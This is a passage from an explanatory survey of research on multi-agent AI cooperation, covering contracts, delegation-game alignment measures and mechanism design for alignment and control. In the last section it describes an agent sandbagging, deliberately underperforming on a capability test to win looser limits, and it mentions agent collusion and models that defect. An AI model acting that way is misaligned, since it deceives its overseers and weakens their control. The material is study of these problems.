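An owner has a reason to send a selfish agent to deal with prosocial ones. In the effort example without a contract, a selfish agent that defects against a prosocial one gets 22, and the prosocial one gets −2. If a contract prevents defection, the selfish agent gets 18 by slacking, and the prosocial one gets 13. Contracts therefore protect prosocial agents, even if they can't make other agents work hard.

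Huang and colleagues warn that a single defector can cause collapse. They suggest that agents inspect one another's source code for prosociality before they cooperate. As in program equilibrium, each agent would need proof of which program the other is running. It would also need evidence that a prosocial prompt reliably produces prosocial behaviour.

Most of the models in the study weren't prosocial by default. Huang and colleagues estimated λ from games without contracts or special prompts, and found it was close to zero for four of the five models. Only GPT-4o, the oldest, had a clearly higher λ, at least about 4. Cooperative AI Foundation's *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* similarly reports that recent models consistently defect in one-shot dilemmas. It adds that prosocial prompts and training can help when providers and users choose to use them.

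Prosocial agents might also make other agents more cooperative. Hsing, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *You Only Align Once*, report that one aligned agent spread cooperation to untrained agents through conversation in a team version of the repeated prisoner's dilemma. An agent whose owner has told it to exploit others may be harder to persuade.

### Agents that act for other people

An agent can also fail the person it represents. Sourbut, Hammond and Wood (2024), in *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games*, study games in which each person, or principal, acts only through an agent. The agents have their own payoffs, but welfare is the average of the principals' payoffs. Four measures, each between 0 and 1, describe the agents:

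- **Individual alignment (IA)** is how closely an agent's preferences match its principal's. After shifting and rescaling both sets of payoffs to a standard size, it is 1 minus half the distance between them.
- **Individual capability (IC)** is how well an agent pursues its own preferences, given what the others do. An agent with a capability of 0.9 gets at least 90% of the way from its worst available payoff to its best.
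- **Collective alignment (CA)** is how closely each agent's preferences match the total welfare of all the agents, with more weight on agents that have more at stake.
- **Collective capability (CC)** is how much of the gap between the worst equilibrium and the best outcome the agents close by working together.

The principals' loss is at most

(4K/n) Σᵢ m̂ᵢ(1 − IAᵢ) + r[(w₀ − w_ε) + (1 − CC)(w* − w₀)] + R.

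Here n is the number of principals, m̂ᵢ is the size of principal i's stakes, and K depends on how we measure distance. The agents' average payoff is w* in the best outcome, w₀ in the worst equilibrium, and w_ε in the worst equilibrium when agents make mistakes. w_ε depends on the agents' individual capability. The factor r converts the agents' payoffs to the principals' scale. The remainder R is zero if this conversion is the same for every pair, or if all agents want the same thing.

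Sourbut and colleagues give an example with two self-driving cars. Route A is worth 6 to each car and route B is worth 2. If both take the same route, congestion reduces its value to each car by 3 on A or 2 on B.

| | Car 2 takes A | Car 2 takes B |
|---|---|---|
| Car 1 takes A | 3, 3 | 6, 2 |
| Car 1 takes B | 2, 6 | 0, 0 |

If the passengers want the same as their cars, the best average is 4, with the cars on different routes. Each measure corresponds to a different way of falling short:

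- With low collective capability, each car chooses A because A is better whatever the other does. The average is 3, a loss of 1, which is exactly what the bound gives.
- With low individual capability, both cars may miscalculate and take B. The average is then 0.
- With low individual alignment, a car may want the wrong route. Suppose passenger 1 actually values B at 6 alone and 3 in traffic, and A at 2 alone and 0 in traffic. The best average is now 6, with car 1 on B. But the cars see no difference between the two ways of splitting up, so they may send car 1 to A, which gives the passengers an average of 2.
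- With low collective alignment, both passengers may want A to themselves. Each would ideally get 6, but no agents, however good, can achieve an average above 4.

The bound can be very loose. In the third case, car 1's individual alignment is about 0.18 under the distance measure that Sourbut and colleagues use in their experiments. The bound is then about 7.1, although the passengers' average can't fall more than 4.5 below the best.

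### When all four measures are high

Capable agents that are perfectly aligned with their own principals can still lose almost all the gains from cooperating. Suppose two such agents get 100 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect, while a lone defector gets 101 and the other gets 0. Each does better by defecting whatever the other does, so both defect.

Similar preferences aren't enough either, as the traveller's dilemma illustrates. Two agents each name a whole number from 2 to 100, and both receive the lower number. If the numbers differ, the agent who named the lower one gets 2 extra and the other loses 2. Both agents mostly prefer high numbers, but each gains by naming one less than the other, so the only equilibrium is for both to name 2.

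If all four measures are perfect, the principals lose nothing. But perfect collective alignment means everyone wants the same outcome, and competing buyers never do.

Without collective alignment, the other three measures aren't enough, because they don't account for how much each principal has at stake. Suppose passenger 2's payoffs are ten times car 2's, while passenger 1's equal car 1's. Each car's preferences still match its passenger's exactly. The passengers' average payoff is 31 if car 2 takes A and 13 if it takes B. The cars regard these outcomes as equally good, so they may choose B and lower the passengers' average by 18. Sourbut and colleagues prove that perfect individual alignment and both kinds of capability achieve the best outcome if the ratio between the scale of an agent's payoffs and its principal's is the same for every pair.

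Money can provide that common scale in a market, but only if the agent knows what the job is worth to its principal. Suppose a purchasing agent cares about speed but its principal cares about accuracy. The agent honestly bids for a fast model, and the provider proves that it ran that model. The principal still gets the wrong service, even though the incentive mechanism and the verification both worked.

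In simulations with random games, the principals' welfare rose with each measure. Alignment was easier to estimate from data than capability, because judging capability requires comparing what agents achieved with outcomes they may never produce.

### When preferences and capabilities are both hidden

Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026), in *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, study what a designer can achieve without knowing an agent's preferences or abilities. In their model, the agent reveals something about itself, for example through its test results. The designer responds with permissions or rewards, and then the agent acts. The mechanism has to prevent the agent from hiding its abilities and then using them against instructions.

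Bergemann and colleagues assume that an agent can conceal a capability but can't fake one. Under this assumption, a designer loses nothing by considering only mechanisms in which the agent does best by being honest and obedient.

How much the designer can achieve then depends on what the rewards can be based on. If rewards can be unlimited in size and based on the exact action and situation, the designer can get the best outcome whatever the agent wants. If they can be based on neither the action nor the situation, the designer can achieve nothing.

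In an intermediate case, the designer sees the action but not the situation. Suppose an agent orders computing capacity for a client. The amount needed is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and the client's loss is the square of the difference between the amount ordered and the amount needed. The agent knows the amount needed but wants to order b more. It can't handle orders above its capability c.

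The designer can set a limit on orders, which prevents some excess but also blocks large orders that the client needs. If the designer knew b and c, the best limit would be the smaller of c and 1 − b. Now suppose the agent is equally likely to be ordinary, with c = 0.8, or strong, with c = 1:

| | Best limit for the ordinary agent | Best limit for the strong agent |
|---|---|---|
| Strong agent more biased (b = 0.4, against 0.1) | 0.8 | 0.6 |
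| Strong agent less biased (b = 0.1, against 0.4) | 0.6 | 0.9 |

In the first row, the strong agent can deliberately do badly on the test (called sandbagging) to get the looser limit of 0.8, so the designer can do no better than ignore the test and set one limit of about 0.71 for both agents. In the second row, the strong agent has no reason to hide its ability and the ordinary agent can't fake it, so the designer does as well as if the designer knew which agent it had.

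Hidden information causes only a small part of the loss in the first row. The average squared error is 0.047 with the common limit and would still be 0.042 if the designer knew the agent's type, mostly because a limit can't correct excessive orders below it. The example assumes the designer could work out the agent's bias from its capability. Two equally capable agents with different biases would be harder to handle.

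A developer who tests its own model can rely on the assumption that agents can't fake capabilities. But a client who buys inference can rely on that assumption only after verifying that the provider still runs the model that passed the test.

Bergemann and colleagues obtain stronger results when there are several agents. If the agents hold sufficiently different beliefs about one another, the designer can achieve any outcome by scoring their reports about each other, as in peer prediction. But this requires rewards that cost nothing and have no upper limit, which rules out ordinary payments. Bergemann and colleagues show only that the desired outcome is one possible equilibrium, and they leave collusion between agents to future work.

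### What each result assumes about verification

| Source | What the designer can check or must know | What a proof of computation would add |
|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | The facts on the contract's record | Evidence of effort, if low effort means running a cheaper model |
| Sourbut and colleagues | Verification isn't part of the model, but calculating the measures requires everyone's payoffs and the agents' behaviour | Confirmation of which agent acted, but not whether it wanted what its principal wanted |
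| Bergemann and colleagues | A minimum level of capability and, in the sandbagging example, the agent's action | Assurance that the agent that passed the test is the one now acting |
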